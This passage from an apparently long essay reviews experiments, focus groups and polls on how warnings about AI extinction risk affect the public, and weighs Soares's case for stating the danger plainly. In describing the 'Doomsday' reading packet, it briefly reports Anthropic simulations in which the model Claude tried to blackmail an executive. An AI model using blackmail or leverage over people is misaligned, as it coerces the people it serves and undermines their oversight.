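These effects are small, but the participants had read only a few sentences. They had not chosen to hear about extinction, and nothing had prepared them for it. If blunt warnings usually backfired with the public, the ratings should have gone down. The average could still hide a minority whose ratings fell. For example, if 35% of readers moved up a point and 10% moved down one, the average would still rise by a quarter of a point.

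Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of those harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
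| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

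The experiments don't settle the whole argument about distraction. A person can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time to debate bills. Critics who complain about distraction are often thinking of this competition for space and time.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Human extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation, so some people may not have pictured literal extinction. If so, a rise in their ratings doesn't show that they understood the claim and came to believe it.

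### The "Doomsday" packet

Critics of the AI industry often complain about anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects what readers believe. They randomly assigned packets of three articles to Americans with no background in computer science and asked about their views before and after reading. They analysed answers from the 815 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

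Two packets explained language models. One said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another two explained recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, with the same contrast in wording. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a research overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

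| Comparison | Readers | Results on 13 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human against neutral wording | 175 and 162 | Evidence of little or no difference on 7, weak evidence of a difference on 1, inconclusive on 5 |
| Recommendation systems, human against neutral wording | 191 and 190 | Evidence of little or no difference on 10, inconclusive on 3 |
| Doomsday packet, before against after | 97 | Evidence of a change on 2, of little or no change on 3, inconclusive on 8 |

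People who read the doomsday material became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the answers are if people's views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A large Bayes factor means a change almost certainly happened, but the change may be small.

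The study was inconclusive about whether the packet changed readers' belief that humans might lose control of AI, the measure closest to the risk argument. The packet made readers more pessimistic about AI but didn't clearly convince them of the danger it described. The finding on safety testing is also less secure, because people answered different questions about it before and after reading. The later questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the packet. Hou and colleagues could have checked this against the four groups that read neutral articles, but they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The result about society doesn't have this problem, because people answered the same question both times.

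Of the 100 people who received the Doomsday packet, 97 passed the comprehension test and stayed in the analysis. These readers could at least follow articles about technology far above their future shock level, though Yudkowsky reportedly doubted that most people could think coherently about it. The test asked for facts, such as what a Microsoft chatbot did in 2016, so it didn't measure reasoning.

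For people who write about AI, the experiment suggests that the choice of facts matters more than the choice of verbs. But it tested only one kind of wording, in neutral articles, so it doesn't show whether "catastrophe" would work better than "extinction", or whether readers would trust a calm account of the danger more than a frightening one.

### Which messages do people choose?

Some campaigners think warnings about AI shouldn't start with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) predict that most people will dismiss a message as stark as the title of Soares's book. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings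 about AI.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

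This method ranks four messages by how compelling people find them, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. People may also have passed over the warnings about extinction because they felt powerless to prevent it, rather than because they disbelieved the warnings. The results are therefore compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, since a message can raise someone's estimate of a danger without making them want to sign anything.

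Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether any message changed what people believed or did. People in their focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Even the most popular theme might therefore lead to little action.

They also discuss an awkward case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*. It affected public opinion even though it showed a full nuclear war, which nobody had experienced. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people have a real event to compare them with.

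The break-in at Hugging Face was such an event, and its full extent became known between two rounds of focus groups on AI risk. The consultancy Engagious describes both rounds in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August, it played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened.

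The planners thought they would have to start with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule. The approach wasn't enough in the first round, when the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei that liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the writers replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and they stopped treating catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

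The groups also brought up films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The new script had admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. The association with fiction doesn't seem to have stopped them from taking the danger seriously.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and its writers changed several things at once. For example, they dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and called AI dehumanising instead. Every group also heard about present problems before catastrophic ones, so we can't tell whether this order helped or whether the story of the break-in would have worked as well by itself.

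In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence, and 52% then said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. The article was based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, whose writing had come seventh of eight when machine-learning researchers rated introductory pieces. The contrast may reflect a difference between lay people and specialists, but Wilson's result, like that of Gates's follow-up, relies on people's own estimates of how much they had changed.

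### Should advocates say it plainly?

Soares believes that people who fear AI have been too timid about saying so. In his 2025 MIRI piece, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and widely shared concern if the speaker does. This is nearly the opposite of Hurford's advice to ration one's weirdness.

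Soares recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the advance praise for the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they had a slight personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But he also says that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they wrote to replied. A reader who thought the book absurd would probably have declined politely, so the endorsements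 are better evidence of what some eminent people will accept than of how often bluntness works.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to ask for tougher rules. They didn't, and the governor vetoed a weakened version. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had still been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, and because a request for annual reports doesn't sound like a response to a threat of extinction. He acknowledges that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

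Yudkowsky's 1999 test was that readers who later learn the whole story should not feel deceived. An advocate who talks about terrorists while privately expecting superintelligence to kill everyone would probably fail it. Soares adds the practical objection that listeners often sense something is missing and trust the speaker less.

He recommends courage in what people say, not in how forcefully they say it. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of telling someone that AI is their most likely cause of death, if the speaker believes it, and thinks it fine to add that the listener need not agree. He disapproves of arguing that even a tiny risk deserves attention because the stakes are so high, when the speaker thinks the risk is large. Another participant had pointed out that people often hear this kind of argument and have learned to ignore it.

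Several commenters agreed with part of his case. One, who did not believe that everyone would die, thought people should work out what they do believe and say it without embarrassment. Another supported stating concerns plainly but warned against treating them as obvious to someone who has never considered them, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. This commenter tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that AI might want to take people's resources. A speaker can do this and still give the whole argument in one conversation, so speaking plainly is partly compatible with introducing the ideas in small steps.

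The two approaches do make different predictions, and the studies bear on some of them.

| Question | If small steps are necessary | If plain speech works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a blunt warning put newcomers off? | Yes | No | On average no, according to Hoes and Gilardi and Kestin and Soares |
| Does a gradual version persuade more people than a blunt one? | Yes | No | None of the studies compared them |
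| Do listeners distrust a warning that understates the speaker's fears? | Not if the speaker is careful | Yes | Anecdotes only |
| Will extinction move people to act? | Less than familiar harms will | Yes, if the speaker is frank | People rank it below jobs and children, according to Trippenbach and colleagues |

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that blunt warnings generally backfire with newcomers. The milder claim, that small steps work better, is still open. A fair test would randomly give some newcomers a frank statement of the risk argument and others a series of texts that reached the same conclusion over several weeks. Researchers would need to record how uneasy each person felt as well as what they believed, because the rule is about shock and none of these studies measured it. They would also need to count the people who gave up partway, since a long series offers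 more chances to lose interest.

A test of Yudkowsky's rule might give a different result now than it would have in 1999. Nearly 89% of participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had used a chatbot. A person who talks to a machine every day may not need to jump four levels to imagine a smarter one, so the rule could be poor advice today even if it was good advice for Yudkowsky's first readers.

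Advocates also have to decide how much to ask for, separately from how frankly to describe the danger. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll that offered 1,007 likely voters several pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. The voters came from an opt-in panel, and the institute campaigns for regulation. Still, the answers suggest that most people don't find a ban unthinkable but prefer something milder when it is offered. Someone could follow Soares's advice about describing the danger and still ask for safety standards, although he would question asking for so little.

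### Does the change last, and does it lead to action?

None of these studies of lay people reports what participants thought a week or a month later. An opinion formed in an hour may fade once people return to ordinary life, or grow stronger if they keep seeing related news. The nearest comparison is Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Five months later, about half of the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but far fewer reported doing anything new at work.

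There is even less evidence about action. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants in some of their experiments a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report the results in the main text of their article. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but agreeing didn't require them to do anything. Searching for information takes some effort, though far less than campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches rose in August 2025, after news reports about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

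Support for action on AI may not depend on believing in catastrophe. In the first round of focus groups, participants backed all six policies that Engagious tested, such as compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the poll that Jain described, voters who thought extinction was likely were hardly more inclined than others to rank AI among their top issues. Advocates of safety rules might therefore gain little by first persuading people that AI could kill everyone, unless the rules make sense only if it could.

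Some people who are already persuaded also have reasons to keep quiet. Soares reports that members of Congress praised his book in private, but at the time of writing none would endorse it publicly. A more convincing argument wouldn't do much to get them to speak up. They may be waiting for a colleague to go first, as in Granovetter's model.
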